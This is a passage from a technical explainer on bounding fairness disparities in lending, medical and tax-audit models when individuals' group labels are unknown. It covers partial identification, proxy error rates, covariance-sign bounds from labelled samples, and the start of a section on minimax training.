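| No proxy, highest | 240 of 280 (85.7%) | 0 of 120 (0%) | +85.7 |
| Neighbourhood known, lowest | 130 of 280 (46.4%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | −45.2 |
| Neighbourhood known, highest | 230 of 280 (82.1%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | +73.8 |

Knowing the neighbourhood narrows the range from 143 points to 119. The three point estimates from the previous section (11.9, 20 and 40 points) all lie inside it.

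The tools are older than fairness audits. Political scientists and statisticians have long studied ecological inference, which means working out how individuals behaved from totals for the places where they live. Economists have written extensively about quantities that data can only narrow to a range, and Kallus and colleagues cite Charles Manski's 2003 book on the subject and his 2005 article on missing data. Financial analysts use the same kind of limits when they know the size of each risk but not how the risks move together. Kallus and colleagues applied these ideas to fairness measures, some of which are harder to bound than a simple average, and showed how to combine the limits across many proxy values.

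### What makes the range wide

In any neighbourhood, the distance between the upper and lower limits on c equals the smallest of four numbers: p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q. This gives a short formula for the width of the whole range:

width = E[min(p, 1 − p, q, 1 − q)] ÷ (P(G = A) × P(G = B)).

The smallest number in Northside is 0.05, because group B is small there, and the smallest number in Southside is 0.45. The average of the two is 0.25, and dividing that by 0.7 × 0.3 gives 1.19, or 119 points. Southside accounts for nine tenths of the total because both groups are large there and the lender approved half the applicants.

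A good proxy can therefore work by predicting either the group or the decision. Suppose the town were more segregated, with 95% of Northside's applicants in group A and only 5% of Southside's, and the lender approved 90% in Northside and 30% in Southside. The disparity would then be between 50 and 70 percentage points. The auditor could report a large disparity in favour of group A without assuming anything about how the lender treated the two groups within each neighbourhood.

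If a group's share of a neighbourhood is smaller than both the share approved and the share rejected, its members could all have been approved or all rejected, so the totals place no limit on the group's approval rate there. A minority spread thinly across many neighbourhoods can therefore have a range of possible approval rates about 100 percentage points wide, however many applicants there are.

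### Why true-positive-rate gaps are harder to bound

Demographic parity depends on each group's approvals divided by its size, which the auditor knows. The true-positive rate is the share of a group's good borrowers who were approved, and the auditor doesn't know how many good borrowers each group has. Changing the assumed labels therefore changes both the numerator and the denominator of the true-positive rate.

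Suppose that 120 of Northside's 140 approved applicants and 30 of its 60 rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose also that 80 of Southside's 100 approved applicants and 40 of its 100 rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender then approved 200 of the 270 applicants who would have repaid.

| | Good borrowers in A, approved | Good borrowers in B, approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 of 180 (61.1%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | −38.9 |
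| Highest | 200 of 220 (90.9%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | +90.9 |

Group A has 180 good borrowers in one case and 220 in the other. The range is 130 points wide, compared with 119 for demographic parity, even though the auditor now has more information. In practice, the auditor may lack that information too, because a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

With two groups, Kallus and colleagues still have an exact formula. Group A's rate is highest when it has as many of the approved good borrowers and as few of the rejected good borrowers as possible, and they show that both can happen together. With more groups or additional assumptions, two combinations of gaps can be possible while a combination halfway between them is not, so standard optimization methods can miss the true extremes. Kallus and colleagues therefore fix a guess for the number of good borrowers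 in each group, so that ordinary linear programming can solve the problem. They repeat this for a grid of guesses and keep the most extreme result.

### Sampling error comes on top

The range for the two neighbourhoods would exist even if the auditor had every application the lender ever received. Sampling error is a separate problem, which arises when approval rates in a sample of applicants differ by chance from the lender's usual rates. Kallus and colleagues stress that sampling error vanishes as the auditor collects more data, but the uncertainty about who belongs to which group doesn't.

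If the 400 applicants were a sample and the auditor knew each neighbourhood's racial mix exactly, a 95% margin of error would add roughly 12 points to each end of the range. With 40,000 applicants it would add about 1 point, but the range itself would still be 119 points wide.

Calculating the margin takes care because the limits switch abruptly between two formulas, for example where p and q are equal. Errors in the estimated probabilities can distort the ends of the range in ways the usual methods don't handle. Kallus and colleagues add correction terms that average zero but cancel most of the effect of those errors. They also estimate the probabilities on one part of the data and apply them to another. The resulting interval contains the whole range, not just the true disparity, in at least 95% of repeated large samples.

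The range depends on one assumption, that the racial mix among applicants with a given proxy value matches the mix in the second dataset. If 45% of Southside's residents belong to group A but only 30% of its loan applicants do, a range calculated from census figures could miss the true disparity. Neither a larger sample nor a wider margin of error would reveal the mistake.

### Mortgages: ranges too wide to use

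Kallus and colleagues tried the method in 2019 on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race. They took a random sample of 14,903 applications from white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000, and set the race labels aside. The full set of applications served as the second dataset. They used the applicant's county, income, or both as proxies for race. They couldn't test BISG because the public data contain no surnames.

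They compared each group's approval rate with that of everyone else. Every range contained the true disparity, but all were wide, and none of the proxies let them rule out a disparity of zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would have done little to narrow the ranges.

None of the proxies predicted approval well. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range. Counties are large and usually contain several racial groups, so a county's totals may be almost useless for estimating a small group's approval rate.

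Every range contained the true disparity, but the study's design makes this weaker evidence for the method. Kallus and colleagues drew their sample from the second dataset, so the two had the same racial mix, apart from chance differences. Under those conditions, the mathematics already guarantees that the range contains the true disparity. The study adds a measure of how wide the range can be with real data.

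### What a smoothness assumption gained

For the income proxy, Kallus and colleagues also tried adding a smoothness assumption. They assumed that the racial mix among approved applicants changes little between nearby incomes, such as $50,000 and $51,000, and that the same is true among rejected applicants. This rules out the strangest possibilities, in which the lender approves only white applicants at one income and only Black applicants at the next.

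The assumption narrowed the range slightly, enough to show that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same. The size of any difference remained unclear, as did whether white applicants or Asian and Pacific Islander applicants had the higher approval rate.

The auditor has to decide how quickly the racial mix may change from one proxy value to another. Kallus and colleagues chose the strictest limit consistent with the totals, so a smoothness assumption of this kind could not have narrowed the range of possible disparities any further. But the data can't show that this limit is correct, because looser limits also fit the totals.

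The choice matters a great deal for Northside and Southside. Suppose we limit how much group A's share can differ between the neighbourhoods, separately among approved and rejected applicants.

| Largest difference allowed in group A's share | Disparity range |
|---|---|
| No limit | −45.2 to 73.8 |
| 60 points | −6.1 to 46.0 |
| 50 points | 11.9 to 34.1 |
| 46.7 points (strictest possible) | 30.2 only |

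Tightening the limit from 60 points to 50 removes zero from the range, and the strictest limit leaves only one value. That value would be wrong for the lender that favoured group A in Southside, whose true disparity was 22.6 points. The example is extreme because it has only two neighbourhoods, and smoothness is more plausible across similar incomes than across separate parts of a town. But an auditor who adopts the strictest limit just because the data permit it could produce a result with the same false precision as a point estimate.

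### Warfarin: what a strong proxy can do

The second case study in the 2019 paper, on dosing the anti-clotting drug warfarin, had better proxies. The right dose varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues used records of 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. They fitted a simple model to predict whether a patient needed a high dose, meaning more than 35 milligrams a week. They then compared true-positive rates, the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one.

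The proxies for race were variants of two genes, the patient's other medications, or both. The gene variants are closely related to race and also help to predict the right dose. Predicting both the group and the outcome narrows the range of disparities the data allow.

With the genetic proxies, the whole range of possible gaps in true-positive rate between Asian patients and everyone else was below zero. The model was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one, and this conclusion required no assumption about how race and outcomes were related among patients with the same gene variants. Adding the medications also gave a clear idea of the size of the gap between white and Asian patients. With both proxies, Black patients had a higher true-positive rate than the other patients combined, but the direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear.

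A car lender has no equivalent of these genes. Surnames come closest for some groups, but they are weak predictors of loan approval. The warfarin study shows that the method can reach firm conclusions in favourable conditions, but those conditions are unusual.

### Combining a company's data with a census

An auditor who can run the model knows more than Kallus and colleagues assume. *Beyond Internal Data*, a 2025 paper that computes fairness measures from separate sources, gives the example of a bank whose model uses savings and occupation. The bank's records show how savings and occupation are related, and a census shows how occupation and ethnicity are related. The auditor knows what the model decides for every combination of savings and occupation, so the only unknown is how savings vary with ethnicity among people in the same occupation.

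The paper lists possible joint distributions. If savings, occupation and ethnicity each have two values, there are eight combinations, and a joint distribution assigns a probability to each. The two data sources impose six independent constraints on the eight probabilities, leaving two free. The researchers tried 100 values for each free probability, which gave up to 10,000 possible distributions, and calculated the disparity for each.

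They tested this in 25,000 simulated audits. In 24,000 of them, they distorted the data so that the two sources disagreed about the variable they shared. Every range still contained the true disparity, which is encouraging because a real census rarely matches a company's applicants exactly. But the ranges for demographic parity averaged 57 points wide, and a range that wide can contain the true disparity even when the data have fairly large errors.

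*Beyond Internal Data* also proposes using the average of all the possible disparities as an estimate. Across the simulations, the mean error of this estimate was only 0.2 points, with a spread of plus or minus 15.1 points. The mean error was small because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out over thousands of random examples. An auditor of one bank has only one example, and an error of 15 points would exceed most tolerances. The average also assumes that every point in the grid of possibilities is equally likely.

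The method did produce a clear answer on a well-known dataset of US incomes. The researchers trained a model to predict high income from capital gains and marital status, and used marital status as the link to sex. Every possible ratio between the rates for the two sexes was below 0.8. A company with this result would have reason for concern under the four-fifths ratio, even if it had never recorded anyone's sex alongside their capital gains.

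Listing every possibility works only for very small problems. With five two-valued variables instead of three (two only in the company's data, two only in the census and one in both), there are 18 free probabilities, and the same grid would have 10³⁶ points. An auditor who needs only the lowest and highest disparity can instead use linear programming, as Kallus and colleagues do, to find them without listing every possibility.

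### A minimum from published totals

Sometimes the auditor knows the groups but can't see any individual decisions. For example, an insurer might publish how many people it flagged as at risk of diabetes in each state, while the government publishes how many people in each state have diabetes. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) calculates how unfair a classifier must be, at a minimum, to produce such totals.

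The audit measures unfairness against equalized odds, as the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common standard of treatment. Because the standard is unknown, the audit uses the one that makes this share smallest. It then searches all the error rates that fit the published totals and reports the lowest unfairness that any of them allows.

The paper's introductory example shows why this gives only a minimum. Two regions have equal populations. In one, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier labels 50% positive. In the other, both figures are 70%. These totals are consistent with a classifier that misclassifies only 10% of people but has different error rates in the two regions, and also with a perfectly fair classifier that has the same error rates in both regions but misclassifies 25%.

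Sabato and Yom-Tov built more than 800 classifiers from 1990 US census records, with the state where people worked as the group, to test how close the minimum comes to the true unfairness. The minimum was often less than half of the true unfairness, with a median of 48% for simple linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees.

They also applied the method to classifiers whose true unfairness was unknown. These classifiers flagged Bing users as having a particular cancer if they wrote something like "I have" followed by its name. Comparing the number of flagged users in each state with official cancer statistics showed that, however individual users were classified, the classifiers' unfairness across states was at least 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer, relative to how common each cancer was.

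The bound is much weaker for two groups, such as men and women, than for many, such as the 50 states. A fair classifier has the same false-positive rate and false-negative rate for everybody, and each group's totals give one equation. Two groups give two equations for these two unknowns, so there is usually a fair classifier that fits the totals. In Sabato and Yom-Tov's tests on the US income data, one classifier's true unfairness by sex was 5.1%, but the minimum was 0.5%. On a dataset of criminal defendants with two racial groups, a classifier with unfairness of 10.4% had a minimum of 3.3%.

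A high minimum disparity is strong evidence against a classifier, because every explanation that fits the totals implies at least that much disparity. A low minimum is not evidence of fairness, since the actual disparity could be larger.

### Are wide ranges useless?

Kallus and colleagues argue that large ranges "serve as an important warning" against drawing conclusions from inadequate data. This is their reply to the obvious objection that a regulator can learn almost nothing from a range of −45 to 74 points. They add that a wide range can still lie entirely on one side of zero, and that an auditor can use the width to judge whether a better proxy would be worth paying for.

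The objection is right about many individual cases. The range and the weighted estimate would both stay the same if the lender began to favour group A in Southside without changing the number of approvals there. But the range would at least include the true disparity both before and after the change.

The ends of the range can also be implausible. To reach −45.2 points, the lender would have to approve 68% of group A's applicants in Northside and none of them in Southside. *Beyond Internal Data* concedes that many of the distributions it includes may be unrealistic, and suggests using further information to rule them out. A regulator who treats −45.2 as a real possibility is ignoring much common sense about how lenders behave.

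A wide range is informative as a warning only if some audits don't produce one. The warfarin and income studies didn't, since their ranges supported definite conclusions. But in lending, with a proxy as weak as county, almost every lender would get the warning, so it would reveal something about the proxy and very little about the lender. I think wide ranges are therefore more useful for deciding what data to obtain than for deciding whether to open a case.

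The ranges can be very useful for deciding which labels to collect. Suppose the auditor of the two neighbourhoods can find out the group of only 200 applicants. Labels for everyone in Northside would hardly help, because 95% of them are in group A. If the lender had treated the groups alike there, the range would still run from −41.7 to 65.5 points. Labels for everyone in Southside would narrow the range to between 19.0 and 31.0 points for the lender that favoured group A there. The auditor can work this out from the width formula before collecting any labels.

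## Restricting the worst case with outside knowledge

An auditor who can't collect labels for all of Southside may still know something about the people whose labels are missing. An employer may have run an anonymous survey that counted how many applicants belong to each group. The seller of a label-predicting program may have measured how often the program is wrong. Some applicants may have disclosed their group. The auditor still doesn't know which group each of the other applicants belongs to, but can rule out some possibilities and look for the worst case among the rest.

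The auditor still assumes the worst, but only among the group-label assignments that outside knowledge leaves plausible. Removing assignments can never widen the disparity range. If the outside knowledge is correct, the resulting range still contains the true disparity. If it is false, the auditor may have removed the true assignment, and the data often won't reveal the mistake.

### Knowing the size of each group

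For the 100 applicants, the unrestricted range ran from −16 to 24 points. Suppose the auditor learns that 55 of the 100 belong to group B. The labels already account for 40 of them, so 15 of the 20 unlabelled people belong to group B and 5 belong to group A. If the model approved x of those five, the disparity is

(24 + x) ÷ 45 − (32 − x) ÷ 55.

This is −4.8 points when x is 0 and 15.4 points when x is 5. Knowing one number about the whole pool halves the width of the range, from 40 points to 20. With a tolerance of 10 points, the verdict is still undetermined, but the model can now fail only if it approved at least four of the five.

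How much the total helps depends on what it turns out to be.

| Size of group B | Unlabelled people in B | Disparity range | Verdict at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6.7 only | Pass |
| 59 | 19 | 4.3 to 8.4 | Pass |
| 55 | 15 | −4.8 to 15.4 | Undetermined |
| 50 | 10 | −16.0 to 24.0 | Undetermined |
| 45 | 5 | −7.3 to 12.9 | Undetermined |
| 40 | 0 | 1.7 only | Pass |

The range is narrow if nearly all the unlabelled people belong to the same group, because there are few ways to assign them to groups. If they split evenly, knowing the total doesn't narrow the range at all.

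The table also shows how a wrong total can mislead an auditor. An auditor who believes that group B has 59 members will pass the model, because no disparity in that row exceeds 8.4 points. If group B actually has 50 members, the disparity could be 24 points. Census figures can easily give a wrong total, because an area's residents may differ from its job applicants.

An auditor who is unsure of a group's exact size can use an interval instead. If group B has between 53 and 57 members, the disparity is between −9.3 and 18.8 points. This disparity range is wider than the one for exactly 55 members, but it remains valid if that count is off by up to two.

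### Finding the extremes with a linear program

With thousands of applicants and several restrictions, the auditor needs an algorithm to find the extremes. Let gᵢ be 1 if applicant i belongs to group A and 0 if the applicant belongs to group B. If the auditor knows the group sizes, n_A and n_B, then

disparity = Σ gᵢŶᵢ ÷ n_A − Σ (1 − gᵢ)Ŷᵢ ÷ n_B.

The decisions Ŷᵢ are known too, so the formula only multiplies each unknown label by a constant and adds up the results. Swapping a rejected member of group A for an approved member of group B adds 1/45 + 1/55, or about 4 points, whatever the other labels are. The restriction on the total, Σ gᵢ = n_A, is also a simple sum. Finding the formula's largest or smallest value under such restrictions is a linear program, which standard software can solve with millions of unknowns.

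The software lets gᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, so it could put three tenths of a person in group A. If the auditor knows only the group totals, this makes no difference, because some assignment of whole people always reaches the extreme. With several overlapping restrictions, the software may find an extreme that requires splitting people between groups. The range is then slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

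When the auditor doesn't know the group sizes, the unknown labels gᵢ also appear in the denominators. Group A's approval rate is Σ gᵢŶᵢ ÷ Σ gᵢ, so the effect of moving one person depends on who else is in the group. Maximizing this rate is a linear-fractional problem, which the Charnes-Cooper change of variables turns back into a linear program.

Suppose the auditor of the 100 applicants doesn't know the totals but has good reason to believe that the model rejected at least a third of group A's unlabelled members. If group A has x approved and y rejected members among the unlabelled, then y must be at least x/2. The auditor wants the largest possible value of

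(24 + x) ÷ (40 + x + y).

The Charnes–Cooper method introduces t = 1 ÷ (40 + x + y) and replaces x and y with u = tx and v = ty. The problem becomes

maximize 24t + u

subject to 40t + u + v = 1, 0 ≤ u ≤ 10t, 0 ≤ v ≤ 10t and v ≥ u/2.

No unknown appears in a denominator any more. The solution is t = 1/55, u = 10/55 and v = 5/55. Dividing u and v by t gives x = 10 and y = 5, so group A's approval rate is at most 34 of 55, or 61.8%.

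A disparity is the difference between two such fractions, and the change of variables removes only one denominator. That doesn't matter in this example, because one assignment gives group A its highest rate and group B its lowest, 22 of 45, or 48.9%. The largest disparity is therefore 12.9 points, down from 24. The lowest is still −16, because the restriction rules out only assignments with too few rejections in group A.

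Under other restrictions, the two rates may reach their extremes at different assignments. The auditor can then solve the ordinary linear program once for each possible size of group A, as Kallus and colleagues do with the number of good borrowers.

### Constraining groups without guessing individuals

In a 2022 poster, Dong and Cousins argued for constraining groups instead of guessing individuals' labels. An auditor may have good evidence that 55 of 100 applicants belong to group B but none about which ones. Imputation turns this evidence into claims about individual applicants, many of them probably wrong, and the errors can be related to the decisions. Restricting the total avoids these claims. The linear program does assign labels, but the auditor uses them only to find the extremes, not to identify anyone's real group.

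This also matters to people who left the box blank on purpose. An auditor who imputes their labels classifies them anyway.

The poster supports its case with an argument but no experiments. Totals often still leave a wide range of possible results, as when the 20 unlabelled people split evenly, which is a weakness of relying on them. To narrow the range further, the auditor usually needs some information about individuals, even if it is unreliable. The auditor can safely use predictions for this if they know how often the predictions are wrong and allow for the worst pattern of errors.

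### Knowing how often a proxy is wrong

The tables for Northside and Southside worked because many applicants shared each value of the proxy. The auditor can't build such tables when the proxy is an X-ray image, because no two patients share a value. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) instead summarizes the proxy by its error rates.

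In one setting, a team has data with group labels and trains a program to predict the group. A second team has the true outcomes but no group labels. It receives the program and the share of people whom the program wrongly places in each group. The second team can then calculate the largest gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between groups that are possible given those error rates.

Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 loan applicants would repay. The program labels 2,500 of these good borrowers as group A, and the lender approves 2,000 of them (80%). It labels the other 2,500 as group B, and the lender approves 1,900 of them (76%). The apparent gap is 4 percentage points. Of all 10,000 applicants, the program wrongly places 100 (1%) in group A and another 100 (1%) in group B.

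In the worst case, all 200 errors are among the good borrowers. The 100 people wrongly placed in group B were all approved, and the 100 wrongly placed in group A were all rejected. Correcting the labels gives group A 2,100 approvals among 2,500 good borrowers (84%) and group B 1,800 among 2,500 (72%), a gap of 12 points. With the opposite pattern, the gap is −4 points.

For the general formula, let r_A be the share of all applicants who are good borrowers and whom the program labels A, and let a_A be their approval rate. Let e_A be the share of all applicants whom the program wrongly labels A. The symbols for group B work the same way. If every error falls among the good borrowers, the groups' true shares are

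m_A = r_A − e_A + e_B and m_B = r_B − e_B + e_A.

The extremes are then

highest gap = (r_A·a_A + e_B) ÷ m_A − (r_B·a_B − e_B) ÷ m_B

lowest gap = (r_A·a_A − e_A) ÷ m_A − (r_B·a_B + e_A) ÷ m_B.

The bound is whichever of the two has the larger absolute value. In the example, r_A and r_B are both 0.25, and e_A and e_B are both 0.01, which again gives 12 and −4 points. For false-positive rates, the auditor applies the same formulas to the people who would not repay.

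The formulas rely on an assumption that the auditor can check. The good borrowers with each predicted label must include at least as many approved people, and at least as many rejected people, as there are wrong labels of that kind. Otherwise the worst case would need more approvals or rejections than exist. In the example, the smallest of these groups has 500 people, far more than the 100 needed.

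Bharti and colleagues contrast this with an earlier approach, which assumes that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions among people with the same group and true outcome. Under that assumption, the true gap is proportional to the apparent gap, but nobody can test it without the missing labels. The worst-case bound doesn't need the assumption, because it lets the mistakes be as closely related to approvals as the numbers allow.

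The assumption sometimes fails the check. One test used 2018 census data from California to predict which low-income people had public health insurance, with sex as the group. The program predicted sex incorrectly for 7% of people. The insurance model had so few false positives that the assumption failed for false-positive rates, so Bharti and colleagues could bound only the true-positive-rate gap. In a test on soccer players' wages, where the program predicted nationality from names, the assumption held for true-positive rates, but only narrowly in one group, where the rate was 93% and the assumption allowed at most 94%.

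### When the error rate comes from somewhere else

The bound is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. If the program for the 10,000 applicants is wrong 2% of the time in each direction instead of 1%, the true-positive-rate gap could be anywhere from −12 to 20 points. An auditor with a tolerance of 15 points who assumed the 1% rate would pass a model whose gap might well exceed that tolerance.

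Bharti and colleagues assume that the data used to measure the errors come from the same population as the audit data. In practice, an auditor may have to borrow error rates from another source, such as a voter file. In their insurance study, Xin and colleagues found that errors in predicting race from names and addresses varied with the racial mix and economic conditions of the ZIP code. An error rate measured on one state's voters could therefore be wrong for a lender's applicants in another state, even if the same program predicts race for both.

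As with group totals, the auditor can allow for this by using a higher error rate than the measured one. In the example, each extra percentage point of error in each direction widens the range by 8 points at each end, because an error rate that is small across all applicants can be large among the good borrowers in one group.

### Adjusting a model to lower the bound

Subtracting the lowest gap from the highest gives

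width = (e_A + e_B) × (1/m_A + 1/m_B).

The model's approval rates don't appear in this formula, so for a given program and population, changing the model can move the range up or down but can't narrow it. The bound is therefore smallest when the range is centred on zero, where it equals half the width. In the example the width is 16 points, so no change to the model can bring the bound below 8 points.

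Bharti and colleagues centre the range by adjusting the model's decisions after training. They use a linear program to set the probability that the final decision is positive for each combination of predicted group and original decision. The program minimises the expected prediction error subject to the centring condition.

A simpler idea is to make the approval rates equal across the predicted groups. This centres the range when the program makes equally many errors in both directions, but it can make the bound worse when the errors are unbalanced.

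Now suppose the program wrongly places 200 members of group A in group B and makes no mistakes the other way. The lender's approval rates are still 80% and 76%.

| Approval rate, predicted A | Approval rate, predicted B | Lowest gap | Highest gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | −8.5 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 78% | 78% | −12.6 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 75.6% | −8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Removing the apparent gap raises the bound from 8.5 points to 12.6 because the lender approves most good borrowers. As a result, 200 hidden rejections would change the groups' rates more than 200 hidden approvals would. This skews the range towards group A doing worse, and a small apparent advantage for group A offsets the skew. If the lender approved half of the good borrowers in each predicted group, hidden approvals and rejections would affect the rates equally, and equal rates would give the lowest bound even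 with these unbalanced errors.

Bharti and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations. When the total error was about 4%, all in one direction, equalizing rates across the predicted groups raised the bound on the false-positive-rate gap above the original model's.

The main test on real data used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One neural network was used to detect abnormal conditions, and another predicted the patient's sex from the image with an error of 2.3%. Before the adjustment, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women could be as large as about 10 points. Afterward, it could be at most about 6 points, and the model's prediction error rose only slightly. The model's developers could certify this limit without knowing any patient's sex in the audit data.

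The result for false positives was much weaker. Few of the X-rays were normal, so the sex predictor's errors, which affected 2.3% of all X-rays, could make up a large share of the normal ones. The rounded rates that Bharti and colleagues report imply a range of possible false-positive-rate gaps nearly 60 points wide, so no adjustment could bring the bound much below 30 points. Equalized odds depends on the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, so even a sex predictor that is right almost 98% of the time is far from enough to certify that this model satisfies it.

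The adjustment lowers the worst possible gap, but not necessarily the true gap. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that in some of their tests, the model with equal rates across predicted groups seems to have the smaller true gap. They reply that a developer without group labels can't see the true gap and can only rely on the bound. That is a good argument if the developer has to give a guarantee, but it is less convincing if the aim is to treat patients as equally as possible, because the developer may be giving up a probable improvement to guard against an unlikely pattern of errors.

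### Using a labelled sample to check directions

Many auditors have group labels for a small sample of people. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sample to check whether each of two familiar estimates is too high or too low.

For Northside and Southside, weighting gave a disparity of 11.9 points and regression on the probabilities gave 40. As before, weighting gives too low a number if, among people with the same predicted probability, the lender approves members of group A more often, so that group and decision have a positive covariance. Regression has a different error. With p as a person's predicted probability of belonging to group A, the regression estimate approaches the following value as the data grow:

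regression = disparity + E[Cov(p, Ŷ | G)] ÷ Var(p).

This covariance is positive if, among members of the same group, the lender more often approves people with a higher predicted probability of being in group A. Regression then overestimates the disparity. If both covariances are positive, the true disparity therefore lies between the two estimates. It also lies between them if both are negative, but the weighting estimate is then the higher one.

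Both covariances are positive for the lender that favoured group A in Southside. Within each group, it also approved people from Northside more often than people from Southside, and people from Northside are more likely to be in group A. Its true disparity of 22.6 points lies between the two estimates. An auditor who knew only the signs of the covariances could report a range of 11.9 to 40 points. Without that knowledge, the range was −45.2 to 73.8 points.

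A single estimate from either method requires assuming that a covariance is zero. Elzayn, Black and colleagues make the much weaker assumption that it has a particular sign, which gives only a range but can be tested on a labelled sample.

If the signs differ, the range can miss the true disparity. Suppose the lender treated Northside's applicants alike but favoured group B in Southside, approving 40 of the 90 people in group A and 60 of the 110 in group B. Weighting and regression would still give 11.9 and 40 points, because the neighbourhood totals are the same, but the true disparity would be 6 points. An auditor who assumed both covariances were positive and set a tolerance of 10 points would fail a model that should pass.

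### Tests on voters and criminal defendants

Elzayn, Black and colleagues tested the method on voter data from six southern US states that record race. In each state they trained a simple model to predict who voted in 2016, then measured gaps between Black and other voters in a sample of 150,000 people. They predicted race from names and addresses and used recorded race for only 1,500 people to check the signs.

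Every range contained the true disparity, allowing for sampling error. The ranges were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues. They almost always showed which group had the higher rate, which the wider ranges never did.

The gain was smaller on a dataset of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The ranges were 1.7 times narrower on average. The test set had only 1,226 people, half of them with labels. Both tests somewhat favour the newer method, because the older one uses no records that contain both race and the model's decisions.

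The auditor could instead estimate the disparity directly from the labelled people. If a quarter of the 1,500 voters were Black and the model predicted that about 60% of each group would vote, this estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The older method's ranges in this test covered about 100 points, so ranges 3.8 times narrower would still be roughly 25 points wide. For a representative sample of this size, the direct estimate could well be more precise.

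The range is more useful when the labelled people differ from the audited population. A direct estimate from such a sample may be wrong, but the signs of the covariances may still be the same in both. Signs can also be easier to establish than sizes, although Elzayn, Black and colleagues warn that a very small sample may not be enough.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The most important application so far is of this kind. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, doesn't record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and predicted race from first names, surnames and addresses.

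To check the signs of the two covariances, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race. Both were positive. The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same predicted probability of being Black, and among taxpayers of the same race, it more often audited those with a higher predicted probability.

There were reasons to expect this. The IRS often audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The credit's rules about which children count make errors more likely for unmarried claimants. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and names and addresses don't fully capture that difference. Research also links distinctively Black names to lower socioeconomic status among Black Americans, and some lower-income taxpayers face more audits.

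With weighting, the estimated audit rates were 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. With regression, the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues also used a linear program to find the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the data and the two signs, and got similar results. The method of Kallus and colleagues couldn't even show whether the audit rate was higher or lower for Black taxpayers.

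Even the lower end of this range is larger than the whole population's audit rate of about 0.5%, so an agency could start looking for the cause without knowing exactly where in the range the true gap lies.

The main risk is that North Carolina's voters differ from the country's taxpayers. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues reweighted the matched sample to resemble the US population, then repeated the check with voter records from six other states. The signs were largely the same. They also tested the range in North Carolina, where they knew the true gap. After they corrected the race probabilities for calibration errors, the range ran from 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the true gap was 0.8.

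The method was less reliable for some subgroups. Among EITC claimants, both signs held, and the national range was about 2.0 to 2.9 points. Among non-claimants, the range was 0.10 to 0.18 points, but the data couldn't establish the sign of the covariance behind the regression estimate, and in North Carolina the true gap was slightly larger than the supposed upper limit. The sign was also wrong for married couples who filed jointly and claimed the credit. An auditor who reports a range for a subgroup therefore has to check the signs within that subgroup, and a labelled sample large enough for the whole population may be too small for this check.

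## Training models against the worst case

The methods described so far use the worst case to judge a finished model or adjust its decisions. Some machine learning researchers use it earlier, while software is still fitting the model to past data. The developer picks the model whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called minimax.

Suppose the lender in Northside and Southside will approve 240 of its 400 applicants and only has to choose how many to approve in each neighbourhood. As before, it knows each neighbourhood's racial mix but not any applicant's group label.

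| Approved in Northside | Approved in Southside | Disparity range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 | −45.2 to 73.8 | 73.8 |
| 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | −57.1 to 50.0 | 57.1 |
| 40 of 200 | 200 of 200 | −57.1 to −45.2 | 57.1 |

The first row is the current model. Approving the same share in both neighbourhoods (second row) lowers the worst case from 73.8 to 57.1 points, the lowest possible for any division of the 240 approvals. The model in the last row has the same worst case, but it must favour group B by at least 45 points, while the model in the second row might have no disparity at all. The two are equally good under the minimax criterion because it depends only on the worst case.

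Even the best choice leaves a worst case far above any reasonable tolerance, because the lender knows too little about who belongs to which group and training can't supply that information.

### The minimax objective

In ordinary training, software adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Minimax training minimizes the worst case instead:

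min over θ of [ max over q in 𝒬 of E_q[loss(θ)] ].

𝒬 is a plausible set of distributions, and E_q is the average under one of them, q. This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). A developer who cares about a disparity can instead keep the ordinary loss and add the worst case as a condition:

minimize average loss(θ), subject to max |D(g, θ)| over g in 𝒫 ≤ tolerance.

Here D(g, θ) is the model's disparity under the label assignment g, and 𝒫 is the plausible set of assignments.

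The software usually alternates between two steps. It holds the model fixed and searches the set for the worst case. Then it holds that worst case fixed and changes the model slightly to reduce the loss or the disparity. It repeats both steps many times because the changed model often has a different worst case. Researchers describe this as a game between the model and an adversary, where the adversary is the search routine.

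What the training protects against depends on what the adversary may vary, which could be people's group labels, the weight given to each person, or the make-up of the population.

### When the adversary changes group labels

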